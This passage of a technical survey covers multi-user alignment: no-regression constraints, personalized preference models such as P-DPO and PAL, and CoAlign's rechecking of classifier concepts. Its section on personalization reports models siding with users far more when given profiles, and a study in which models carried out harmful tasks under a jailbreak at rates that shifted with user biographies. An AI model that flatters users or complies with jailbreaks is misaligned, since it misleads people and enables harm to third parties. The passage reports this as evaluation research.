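Only the new method helped both users, but protecting user 2 limited user 1 to about a third of the gain available from self-play. The study doesn't show whether the method works for language models or for more than two users. With many users, unanimous agreement could become rare. If people ranked responses independently and at random, two people would agree on half of all pairs, but ten people would all agree on only one pair in 512. Real people agree more often than that, for example when one response is correct and the other is nonsense, but the method would leave the model unchanged on most matters of taste.

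### The no-regression constraint

A less strict approach is to let the developer trade gains and losses within a group while forbidding losses to any group as a whole. Let *W*_g(π) be the average welfare of group *g* under policy π, let *w*_g be the group's share of users, and let π₀ be the current model. The developer maximizes

Σ_g *w*_g *W*_g(π) − β × KL(π, reference model)

subject to, for every group *g*,

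*W*_g(π) ≥ *W*_g(π₀) − ε

where ε is the tolerance, the largest loss that the developer will accept for any group. The KL penalty applies to every change, good or bad, while the constraint rules out only losses. It also needs less information than a max-min objective. Each group's welfare appears on both sides, so adding ten to all of that group's scores makes no difference. The developer has to know how much the update changed things for each group, but not which group is better off.

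The nearest published version is *harm-bounded alignment*, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines as maximizing total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor. If each floor is the person's current welfare minus a tolerance, this gives the constraint above, applied to individuals instead of groups.

Training software usually maximizes a single number, so it needs a way to turn the constraint into part of the score. The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty rate λ_g for each group that rises or falls during training. The software maximizes

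Σ_g *w*_g *W*_g(π) + Σ_g λ_g [*W*_g(π) − *W*_g(π₀) + ε] − β × KL(π, reference model)

and after each round it adjusts every multiplier:

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + step size × [*W*_g(π₀) − ε − *W*_g(π)])

If a group falls below its floor, its multiplier rises, and the next round gives more weight to that group's welfare. The multiplier shrinks toward zero while the group is above its floor, so once every group is safely above its floor, the weights return to those of the ordinary average. Group-robust training also raises some groups' weights, but it always favors the group with the highest loss.

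In the opening example, with no tolerance or KL penalty, only group B's multiplier, λ, matters, because no candidate harms group A. P's score is 0.75 − 0.20λ, Q's is 0.665 + 0.10λ and R's is 0.676 + 0.02λ. Training starts at λ = 0, where P scores highest. P leaves group B below its floor, so λ rises until it passes 0.283, where Q overtakes P. Q puts group B above its floor, so λ falls again. R never has the highest score, although it is the best of the three finished models that harm nobody.

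The multiplier settles near 0.283, and the policies visited along the way average out to one that behaves like P a third of the time and like Q otherwise. This mixture would give group A 0.733 and group B exactly 0.60, for an average of 0.693, which is better than R's 0.676. A developer who can train such a mixture should prefer it to R if users don't mind the inconsistency. If the developer must release P, Q or R, they can check the table without using a multiplier.

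The software must estimate each group's welfare from a reward model or new comparisons, so a group can end up worse off while its estimated welfare stays above the floor. None of the experiments in this section trained a language model under this constraint, so how well it works in practice is an open question.

### Objections and replies

The constraint favors the people whom the current model already serves well. If group A has 0.90 and group B has 0.30, the developer may not release a model that gives them 0.60 and 0.50, regardless of why the first model favored group A. The order of updates also matters, even if the groups start out equal. Releasing R sets the floors at 0.70 and 0.62, which rules out Q, and releasing Q first would have ruled out R.

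The floor doesn't have to be the current model. *Algorithmic Impact* lists several alternatives, such as what each person would get from a random model, or slightly less than that, with the shortfall limited to a small fraction of the most they could gain. Another is the max-min value, which is the highest minimum welfare that any option can give everyone. The developer then picks the option with the greatest total welfare that meets this floor. With a floor of 0.50 for everyone, the move to 0.60 and 0.50 would be allowed. This answers the objection but gives up the constraint's main practical advantage, because a common floor requires a shared welfare scale, which preference comparisons can't supply. A developer could also keep the current model as the floor and accept larger losses for groups that have clearly benefited from past bias, but would again have to decide which groups those are.

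Another objection is that the constraint may block nearly every update as the number of groups grows. If an update has a 90% chance of leaving each group unharmed, independently of the others, it has a 12% chance of harming none of 20 groups and a 0.5% chance of harming none of 50. Groups usually overlap, so the real chances are higher, but they still fall as groups are added.

A tolerance helps, though small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group could lose 0.20 over 20 updates, as much as group B loses at once under P. The developer can prevent this by measuring losses against a fixed older model instead of the latest one. Narrowing an update's scope also helps, since a correction that only affects Python questions is unlikely to harm people who never ask them. If the model can respond differently to different people, as in Brodkey and colleagues' work, one group can gain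 without making another worse off.

The constraint also needs group labels, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to collect. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering avoids this by inferring groups from people's choices. In their simulations, it sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Chidambaram and colleagues' method instead gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. They also prove that if each person makes only one choice between two responses, no amount of data is enough to identify the underlying types of user. Under a simple model of rewards, asking each person to pick the best of three responses is enough to identify them.

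Inferred groups bring together people who make similar choices, so they can miss harm to people who have something else in common. Speakers of a minority language, for example, may share most of their tastes with everyone else and still get worse answers after an update. Clustering by taste would spread them across several groups, and each group's average could rise while their answers got worse. To protect them, the developer has to know to check them as a separate group.

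## One set of weights that responds differently to different users

A developer can avoid choosing between short and long answers by giving the model information about who is asking, which is called *conditioning*. The probability of a response *y* then depends on a description of the user, *u*, as well as the prompt *x*:

π(*y* | *x*, *u*)

Everyone still uses the same weights. In the earlier 60/40 example, a model that always answered briefly pleased 60% of users. A model conditioned on *u* could please every user, provided that the kind of answer each one wants can be inferred from *u*.

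### Profiles and memory

The simplest description of a user is text in the prompt, which the user can write or software can assemble from earlier conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) imitates commercial chatbots with a prompt that includes a profile of the user, with details such as age, job and health. A separate step searches the user's past conversations for the three passages most similar to the new question and adds them to the prompt.

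A profile needs no training, and the user can read and correct it. But it contains only what someone could put into words, and it works only as well as the model follows it.

### A learned vector for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents P-RLHF, a method that learns the description from people's choices. It takes a prompt, two responses, the user's choice and an ID number for that user. It uses the ID to look up a set of numbers, the *user vector*, and places it in front of the prompt, where it takes up the space of ten tokens. Training adjusts the user vectors and the model together.

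In the simplest version, user *i* has the vector

*e*ᵢ = *e*₀ + *o*ᵢ

where *e*₀ is a generic vector and *o*ᵢ is a personal offset. The training loss, called P-DPO, applies DPO to each comparison twice:

*L* = α *L*(DPO, user's own vector) + (1 − α) *L*(DPO, generic vector)

The second term trains the generic vector on everyone's choices, and the model uses that vector for anyone who has given no feedback. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5.

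The test of P-DPO used summaries of Reddit posts, with about 2,300 comparisons from each of ten annotators. Simulated choices replaced the annotators' real ones, so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO ranked the two summaries correctly 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority. P-DPO raised these figures to 89% and 94%.

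The trained model produced empty summaries for the three minority annotators. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because someone who always prefers the shorter text would prefer an empty summary to any other. Real people who like short summaries would not, but their comparisons might never show how short is too short, because every summary they compared would contain some text.

### Mixtures of prototypes

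P-RLHF has to learn a whole vector for each person, which takes a lot of feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, reduce the amount by assuming that everyone is a mixture of a few typical users, or *prototypes*. In one version of their reward model, user *i*'s score for a response is

*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *s*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

where *s*ₖ is prototype *k*'s score and *w*ᵢₖ is the user's weight on that prototype. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A network reads numerical representations of the prompt and response and computes the prototype scores. Training fits the shared network to everybody's comparisons and each person's weights to their own, with a loss that rewards scoring the chosen response above the rejected one.

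Suppose one prototype scores a short summary 2 and a long one 0, and the other prototype does the reverse. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives the short summary 1.5 and the long one 0.5, so under Bradley-Terry they would choose the short one 73% of the time. For a new user, the software freezes the shared network and learns only the weights, here a single number. Under simplifying assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of judgments each new user must provide grows with the number of prototypes instead of the much larger number of dimensions in the text representation.

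The team used Li and colleagues' simulated length preferences and two prototypes. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of summaries correctly.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL received ten judgments from each new user and P-DPO received none, so the last column doesn't show that PAL learns better from the same feedback. The task also suits PAL unusually well, because there are only two kinds of user and a few choices are enough to tell which kind someone is.

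PAL cannot represent users whose tastes fall outside the range of its prototypes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, no mixture of the two prototypes can represent a user who favors short summaries by more than two points, or one who wants more humor.

### Dials for named qualities

A developer can also let users adjust the model directly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model whose input includes how much weight to give each reward, such as helpfulness or humor. This single model is trained to cover every combination of weights, whereas Xiong and Singh's projection method keeps one model per objective and combines their outputs. For each combination, the method aims for a response on the *Pareto front*, where no reward can rise without another falling. The paper reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one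 graphics processor, also handled combinations it had not seen in training.

Users can understand a dial marked "brevity" more easily than a vector, but they can adjust only the qualities that the developer chose. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) instead learns the basic rewards from data and estimates the weight a user gives each one from their answers to a series of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain answers worked better than choosing them at random.

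*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) learns a direction inside the model for each user and personalizes responses by moving along it. Moving half the learned distance gave nearly the full benefit on several measures, and moving too far made the responses worse.

### Vectors and profiles with real people

In simulations, learned vectors usually beat text descriptions of users. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play six users with different tastes and compared P-DPO with the same base model given each user's true preferences in its prompt. P-DPO won 70% of the comparisons on average, though it had to infer the preferences from feedback. When they trained on real conversations from PRISM, P-DPO won 62 to 66% of comparisons with a DPO model that had only the users' written profiles. But that test covered just 76 responses for 20 users, counted ties as wins for both sides, and used GPT-4o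 to guess what each user would prefer.

*PRISM-X* asked 530 of PRISM's users directly for their opinions of four models, without telling them which was which. The first model was trained with P-DPO and used the participant's own vector. The second was trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings. The third was the original Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The fourth was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a profile of the participant in its prompt.

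| Model | Share of first choices after one response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Own vector | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

On a rating scale from 0 to 100, learning a separate vector for each person added about a point and a half to what pooled training had already achieved. The profiles made things worse, partly because people tended to choose longer responses and the models with profiles wrote the shortest ones. After an adjustment for length, the profiles' disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant, while the personal vectors kept an advantage over the original model. The researchers didn't try to optimize their prompts, and they expect profiles to work better in the larger models that companies deploy.

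*PRISM-X* also gives a reason to distrust the simulated results. GPT-4o read the same four conversations as each participant, along with the participant's profile, and identified their favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

The small benefit from personal vectors may mean that real users disagree less than simulated ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that each of the five busiest Reddit annotators agreed with the majority in 81 to 87% of their real choices. The simulated length preferences had removed most of that agreement. A model trained on pooled data can also adapt to users indirectly, since people who want different things often ask different questions.

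Dong and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on datasets with five to eight users each. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by as much as 36%. A reward model with learned user vectors, based on Li and colleagues' work, was the most accurate on all three datasets. It beat separate reward models trained for each person by up to 6%, presumably because one person's choices also help predict those of others with similar tastes.

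### New users and the default

In Dong and colleagues' assessment, learned user vectors were the most accurate method for known users and served minority users well, but they adapted poorly to new users. Two other methods adapted better but did not protect minority users.

The developer has to choose a default for users with no history. P-RLHF trains its generic vector on every comparison equally, so people who give the most feedback influence it most. In the Reddit experiment, this vector produced summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO, which suited the majority. A newcomer who likes short summaries would keep getting long ones until they gave enough feedback for the developer to train a personal vector. PAL could start newcomers at the average of existing users' weights, which raises the same problem. A developer could instead choose the default with a max-min objective.

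Newcomers have to give less feedback if their weights start from a better point. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also represents each person as a set of weights on shared rewards, but it trains the starting weights to be easy to adjust. The software splits each training user's comparisons into two sets. It adjusts the weights on the first set, tests the result on the second, and then changes the starting weights and shared rewards so that the next adjustment will work better. It then adjusts a newcomer's weights in the same way, using their first few comparisons.

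The method also gives extra weight to people whose preferences are hard to learn, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority. As with the group weights in the previous section, some of that weight may go to people who simply choose inconsistently.

Newer tests use smaller, more realistic amounts of feedback. *PerSPL* (2026) uses conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and gives methods 25 labeled comparisons for each known user and 12 for each new one. That is about a hundredth of what Li and colleagues had for each Reddit annotator.

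### When personalization makes answers worse

More information about a user can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models questions that they could answer well without knowing anything about the user, and compared their responses with and without a user profile. The table shows some of the models' scores in both cases, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Model | Avoids irrelevant personal details | Mentions options useful to this user | Avoids siding with the user |
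|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 → 45.5 | 80.0 → 40.6 | 99.8 → 40.1 |

All 13 models got worse on all three measures. The middle column is especially troubling because it counts only options that would have been useful to that particular user. The options the models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health.

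The size of the effect is uncertain. Language models did most of the scoring, although six human reviewers agreed with 84 to 90% of the judgments they checked. A statistical analysis in the same paper puts the loss of useful options from a profile at only about 5.5 percentage points. Some of the changes may be welcome, such as a gentler tone for someone who is upset.

Part of the problem remained after the model was told to consider first whether it needed the personal information. With both a profile and retrieved memories in the prompt, the instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. Its score for useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9.

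A profile can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. A model this responsive will follow a mistaken profile as readily as a correct one, and Hao and colleagues found that mistakes are likely when software extracts the profile from chats. *PRISM-X*'s participants gave methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

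Personalization may harm users in ways that they can't easily notice. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) simulated students with small language models, which learned facts from larger ones. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had personal information about them. No people took part, so the effect on human learners is unknown.

### Answers that should not depend on the user

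Some disagreements are not for individual users to settle. A user may sincerely want help with a fraud, but the answer also affects the victim. Li and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to assume common preferences about facts and safety. A developer can prevent *u* from changing how the model handles these matters, for example by giving every profile the same rules on refusals.

Making a model ignore the user on such matters is harder than writing the rule. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models harmful tasks along with a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around safety training. Adding a short biography of the user lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score for carrying out the tasks from 55.9% to 51.5%, and a biography that also disclosed a mental health condition lowered it to 43.8%. The same additions had the opposite effect on Gemini 3 Pro, raising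 its score from 22.8% to about 28%.

Training on individual preferences can also weaken safety. Dong and colleagues tested personalized reward models on general benchmarks and found losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call the *personalization tax*. A policy trained on such a reward model could become less safe even if its users had only expressed opinions about style.

### Retraining still reaches everyone

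Conditioning gives users different answers from the same weights, but those answers can still change when the weights are updated. P-RLHF trains the user vectors and the model together, so further training for new users can change how the model responds to an existing user's vector. Recomputing everyone's vectors may help, but the developer would still need to check that the responses suit each person as well as before.

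PAL is safer in this respect because adding a user changes only that user's weights, as long as the shared network stays frozen. Chen and colleagues suggest that future versions could keep learning new prototypes for people the existing ones don't fit. If this also changed the shared network or the existing prototypes, it could change the scores for people PAL already served well.

Updating a model may change how a written profile affects its responses, even if the profile's text stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 received the same profiles, but the larger model sided with users far more. A company that switched its users from one model to the other would therefore change how their profiles worked.

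## Adding users' concepts one at a time and rechecking the earlier ones

A developer who retrains a shared model needs to know whether it still does what earlier users asked for, and those users may not be available to check. CoAlign (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) keeps a small model of each user's request and compares every new version of the shared model with all of these small models. An earlier version of the paper, *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023), called the method CoDev.

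CoAlign was built for text classifiers, which give each text one label from a short list, such as positive, negative or neutral. This makes a classifier much easier to check than a chatbot, which could answer the same question well in thousands of ways.

### One local model per user

In CoAlign, a *concept* is a set of inputs together with the labels a user wants for them. For example, the concept "religion carries no sentiment" covers sentences with religious words. Users can't list every such sentence, so CoAlign assumes only that they can supply a few examples, judge whether a given sentence belongs to their concept, and label it correctly.

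The software trains a *local model* on one user's concept alone. It trains the *global model*, which people use, on the original data and everyone's concepts. Within a narrow subject, the right labels tend to follow a simple pattern, so a local model can learn them from few examples, but its labels on other subjects are meaningless.

The goal is to make the global model's average error as small as possible:

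(*E*₀ + *E*₁ + … + *E*ₖ) / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the number of users, *E*₀ is the error rate on the original data, and each other *E*ᵢ is the error rate on user *i*'s concept. Every concept has the same weight, however rarely its inputs come up in practice. With nine users, one user's concept about battery reviews counts for a tenth of the total, as much as the original data.

Like any average, this one can improve while some users lose out. CoAlign protects them through its procedure, which checks each concept separately.

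### Teaching the model one concept

The user starts with a few labeled *seed* examples. In a pilot study, a user working on how a sentiment classifier treats Islam labeled "Alice practices Islam" neutral and "Lewis is a terrorist" negative. The software trains the local model on the seeds and puts some of them in a prompt for GPT-3, which writes similar sentences. A long list of examples keeps GPT-3's sentences on the subject, while a short one lets them range more widely.

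Both models then label the new sentences, and the software mostly shows the user those on which the models disagree. It picks each sentence with a probability proportional to the gap between the two models' outputs. If the global model gives "neutral" a probability of 90% and the local model gives it 20%, the gap is 0.7, and that sentence is seven times as likely to be picked as one with a gap of 0.1. The software uses the same rule to choose examples for the next GPT-3 prompt, which steers GPT-3 toward sentences on which the models disagree.

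The user rejects sentences that don't belong to the concept and labels the rest. Because the models disagree, each label shows that at least one of them is wrong. In the pilot, the user marked it as a mistake when the global model labeled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative and when the local model labeled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral. After several batches, the software trains both models further on the new labels and starts another round. It stops when a round adds no new labels.

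This search can miss errors that both models make, because it looks for sentences on which they disagree. The software therefore also shows the user some sentences on which they agree, though fewer as the local model improves. The search can also miss errors in any part of the concept that GPT-3 can't reach through a chain of similar sentences. If all the seeds are about Islam, GPT-3 may never write a sentence about Buddhism, and the two models could appear to agree on the whole concept when that part hasn't been tested.

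### Checking everyone else's concepts

Once a user finishes, the software runs the same loop for every earlier concept, comparing the new global model with that concept's local model. It asks for labels only where the update caused a new disagreement. Suppose an earlier user taught the model that "I love" followed by almost anything is positive. After someone adds the religion concept, the global model labels "I love Islam" neutral, but the earlier user's local model still labels it positive. The software shows the sentence to a person and adds their label to the earlier concept's data.

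The software treats the original model as one more user, which protects behavior that nobody has described as a concept. The original dataset is often too large for repeated training, so each time the software picks only the examples on which the original and new models differ most.

Khani and Ribeiro compare the recheck to regression testing, where programmers rerun old tests after each change. An ordinary test has a fixed input and an expected output. A local model can also label sentences that nobody wrote in advance, so it can find *negative flips* that a fixed list of tests would miss. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. But the local model can be wrong too, and it doesn't change when its user's opinion does.

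The paper gives two accounts of who has to resolve a conflict. The main text makes the new user responsible for not breaking other people's concepts, but a diagram of several users shows the software prompting the earlier user for more data. If the problem is interference, either user can answer, because both would give the same label. If the users disagree, the outcome depends on who labels the disputed sentences, since the new user can overrule the earlier one and the earlier user can block the change.

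### An example with three numbers

Khani and Ribeiro use a model simple enough to solve by hand to show how interference arises. Each input is a list of three numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. When several sets of weights fit the training data, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

The user's concept covers inputs whose first two numbers are equal. The user supplies one example, [1, 1, 0], with the label 2. The smallest weights that fit it are

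local model = [1, 1, 0]

because 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The third weight is zero, since nothing in the example suggests that the third number matters.

The original data also contain one example, [0, 1, 1], again with the label 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are

global model = [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]

This model gives exactly 2 for each of them, so a developer who checked only the training data would find no errors. But the input [0, 0, 1] also belongs to the concept, since its first two numbers are equal. The local model gives it 0 and the global model gives it 2/3. Fitting the original example moved the third weight away from zero, and no example in either dataset keeps that weight at zero.

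The software shows [0, 0, 1] to the user, who labels it 0. With this third example, the only weights that fit everything are

global model = [0, 2, 0]

The two models still have different weights, but they now agree on every input in the concept, since both give 2*a* for any [*a*, *a*, *c*]. They can still disagree outside the concept. For [1, −1, 0], the local model gives 0 and the global model gives −2.

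If the user had labeled [0, 0, 1] as 1, the local model would have been wrong, and both models would have moved to [1, 1, 1].

For linear models like this one, Khani and Ribeiro prove two upper limits on how much work users have to do. Both assume that the labels contain no errors and that any direction in which the user's examples haven't varied doesn't affect the correct answer. While a user is teaching one concept, the number of disagreements can't exceed the number of independent directions in which the user's examples haven't varied but the original data can change the weights. The example has one such direction, the third number, so one label is enough to resolve the disagreement.

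The other limit covers how often users have to add data because their concepts interfere. It is the sum of a similar count for every concept, but each count includes any direction in which other concepts could vary, even if nobody has supplied an example yet. That makes the limit larger, because data that repair one concept can disturb another. Neither proof applies to neural networks, which can also change in ways that a small set of directions can't describe.

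### From fixed tests to adaptive ones

CoAlign builds on two earlier tools for testing classifiers. The first is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues describe in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It helps people write many small tests from templates. Some tests have a known right answer, while others only specify how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame." shouldn't make it more positive. Swapping locations changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment classifier in 20.8% of cases.

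These tests revealed faults that ordinary accuracy scores had hidden. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. A version of the language model RoBERTa got 91.3% of an ordinary test set right, but failed every test that used pairs like "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?"

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces the second tool, AdaTest, which helps users write tests faster and repair the faults they find. GPT-3 proposes tests, the software runs them, and the user picks the good ones from those the model fails or nearly fails. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The developer then trains the model on the failed tests and looks for new failures, since the training may have introduced other faults.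 In one example, training a sentiment model to label neutral statements about immigration as neutral also made it label "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral, and the next round of tests found this error.

Ribeiro and Lundberg concluded that these repairs rarely damaged anything else. They checked the repaired models on CheckList's topics, 53 for the Quora task and 39 for sentiment, and in most cases no topic broke. But they counted a topic as broken only if its failure rate rose from below 20% to above 20%, so a rise from 2% to 18% or from 30% to 60% would not have counted. The tests also came from fixed templates, so they could miss new failures on sentences that don't fit those templates.

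### What the experiments found

Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to repair a model's errors on six CheckList concepts for the Quora task. When Khani and Ribeiro applied CoAlign to the same concepts, it quickly found about five more categories of error in each. For example, the repaired model wrongly treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as the same question, and it failed to recognize that becoming blind means losing one's sight.

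They then tested two pairs of concepts for interference. For each pair, they trained one model on the original concept and another on both concepts. They generated new cases from the original concept, picked 50 on which the two models disagreed, and labeled these themselves. The table shows how many of these cases only the first model got right and how many only the second did.

| Original concept, then new concept | Broken, CoAlign | Broken, AdaTest | Fixed, CoAlign | Fixed, AdaTest |
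|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" means "not negative", then an added modifier changes the question | 7 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Synonyms mean the same, then "less X" means "more of X's opposite" | 9 | 18 | 20 | 18 |

The concepts in the first pair require opposite treatment of extra words. "A person who is not negative" means the same as the shorter "a positive person", while "an accredited photographer" means something different from "a photographer". A model that learns to treat extra words as a sign of a different question will get the original concept wrong. CoAlign's data caused far less of this damage, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for the second pair, 9 against 18, is weaker evidence.

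These counts don't show how often each method broke the original concept overall, because all 50 cases came from inputs on which the models disagreed. If one method's models disagreed on 1% of inputs and the other's on 10%, the difference in total damage could be much larger than the table suggests, or reversed, depending on which method had the higher rate. The classifier has only two possible answers, so when two models disagree, one of them is right. The 38 cases missing from CoAlign's total for the first pair must therefore be ones the researchers discarded as invalid, irrelevant or unclear. CoAlign broke the original concept in 7 of the remaining 12 cases, compared with 24 of 26 for AdaTest.

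In another experiment, the team simulated a user whose examples were misleading. The concept covered Amazon reviews that contained "battery life" or "my skin". In the seed data, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative, so a model could score well by looking only at the subject. CoAlign started from ten such reviews and added 50 more cases. A larger classifier with 98.6% accuracy supplied the labels in place of a user.

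CoAlign was 94.5% accurate on the full range of battery and skin reviews. Training on an equal number of reviews from the misleading set gave 80.7%, slightly worse than the 82.6% before any training. On the misleading kind of review alone, this plain method scored 98.6% and CoAlign 94.9%, so a developer who tested the models only on examples like the user's own would have picked the wrong one. However, the plain method never received a positive skin review, while GPT-3 could generate one. The experiment supports looking beyond the user's examples, but it can't separate the local model's contribution from GPT-3's.

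A third experiment does isolate the effect of the rule for choosing which examples to label. The researchers removed GPT-3 and had each method choose from the same pool of examples. They compared CoAlign with random choice and *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the examples where the global model's predictions are least certain and needs no local models. One task had two concepts about logical inference (for example, "All cats like tuna" implies "All small cats like tuna"). The other had reviews from four product categories. The scores are averages over ten runs.

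| Accuracy | Random | Uncertainty | CoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, average | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Inference, worst concept | 87.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Reviews, average | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Reviews, worst concept | 85.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

CoAlign beat uncertainty sampling by 0.3 points on average and 0.1 for the worst-served concept, and the paper gives no margins of error. Using local models to choose examples therefore helped little here. They might be more useful for rechecking old concepts, but in this experiment the model learned all the concepts at the same time. The interference test added only two concepts in sequence, so the experiments don't show whether the procedure still works after ten or a hundred users.

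The pilot study had four participants, one computer scientist and three people with no background in AI. Each worked on a chosen concept for five to seven rounds and reported that the model had come closer to what they wanted. By then, the software was producing sentences such as "Men have caused most of the wars", and participants could no longer decide how to label them. Khani and Ribeiro interpret this as a sign that the model had learned the clear cases. They did not measure accuracy or test whether the participants' concepts interfered with each other.

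### Twelve people's data in one model

*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023), a follow-up with more people, gives a better idea of what happens when people's data are combined. It used software to group similar inputs into clusters and find those on which a classifier did badly. Twelve people each took one cluster and spent up to 90 minutes labeling sentences generated by GPT-3. As in CoAlign, a local model for each cluster helped choose the sentences.

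Before choosing the clusters, the team estimated whether more data would help. They trained the model on extra examples from a cluster and measured two changes in accuracy. The gain on other examples from the same cluster showed whether the model could learn it. For interference, they used

accuracy on all validation data before − accuracy on all validation data after

A positive number means that the extra training did more harm than good overall.

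Ten of the people worked on logical inference. The team tested each person's data separately and then trained one model on everyone's. The table shows the accuracy on five of the ten clusters and the average over all ten. The team numbered the clusters from least to most accurate.

| Cluster | Before | With its own data | With everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% | 51.9% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
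| 5 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 7 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 74.3% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| Average of all ten | 60.6% | 65.0% | 64.9% |

The averages for separate and pooled training are almost identical, but pooling helped five clusters and hurt three. Cluster 5 lost everything it had gained from separate training. Clusters 1 and 7 gained nothing from their own data alone and improved only when other people's data was added. He and colleagues suggest that a sentence may fit several patterns at once, so data for one cluster can help another.

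No cluster ended up below its starting point, so the pooled update satisfies the no-regression constraint. Accuracy on the general test set also rose slightly, from 93.5% to 93.6%. But the 90 minutes one person spent on cluster 5 arguably achieved nothing. Some of these differences may come from very few sentences. Cluster 5's scores are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that its test set was small and that its loss may amount to one or two sentences.

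The 12 people worked separately, and the team merged their data afterward. The inference clusters interfered with each other enough that the researchers had to give the new data half the weight of the original examples. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully account for relationships between clusters. A CoAlign recheck is meant to handle these relationships by collecting more labels on clusters 4, 5 and 8 after the merge, but the researchers did not test one.

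### When there is no single right label

CoAlign relies on the assumption that every input has one true label, so that enough labels and a capable enough model can satisfy everyone's concepts at once. Khani and Ribeiro acknowledge that in sentiment and toxicity tasks, different users may find different labels acceptable. The end of their pilot suggests that even one person may not have a settled view of the right label.

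Suppose two users label "I'm Muslim" differently. The recheck finds that the new global model disagrees with the earlier user's local model, so the software asks the earlier user, who labels the sentence neutral again. After retraining, the global model may disagree with the new user's local model, so the software asks the new user. Nothing in the procedure ends this exchange. Each round adds labels from only one user, so the global model could end up following whichever user keeps answering longer. A developer would need to add a rule that stops training when two users have labeled the same sentence differently and refers the conflict to some other process.

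Contradictory labels also limit what more data can achieve. He et al. tried their method on the Quora task and found high interference however they formed the clusters. The dataset labels "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as the same question, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" as different ones. They blame inconsistent labeling and recommend cleaning the labels before adding data, since adding it anyway brought no real benefit. That is reasonable advice if the annotators were careless, but if they sincerely disagreed, cleaning the labels would mean choosing between them.

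### What rechecking costs

Each new concept has to be compared with every earlier one. Ten users require 45 comparisons, 100 users require 4,950, and 1,000 users require almost half a million. These are minimums, because a repair changes the global model and may require another round of checks. Small classifiers run quickly, but each comparison also requires a large language model to generate new sentences.

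People's time is likely to run out before computing power does. Suppose adding a concept had a 2% chance of causing a new disagreement on each earlier concept, independently of the others. With 100 earlier concepts, the chance of at least one disagreement would be 87%. Someone would then have to label more sentences, perhaps years after the user who cared about the affected concept had left. The local model can still flag disagreements with the global model, but it can't determine which of them is wrong.

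Developers would save work by not rechecking concepts that look unrelated to the new one. In the linear example, skipping a concept is safe if it and the new one vary in directions at right angles to each other. In a neural network, a developer can't easily tell in advance which concepts will interfere, as the experiments on leakage between traits and topics showed. As a compromise, the developer could recheck similar concepts and a random selection of the others after every update.

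### Replacing the label in open-ended chat

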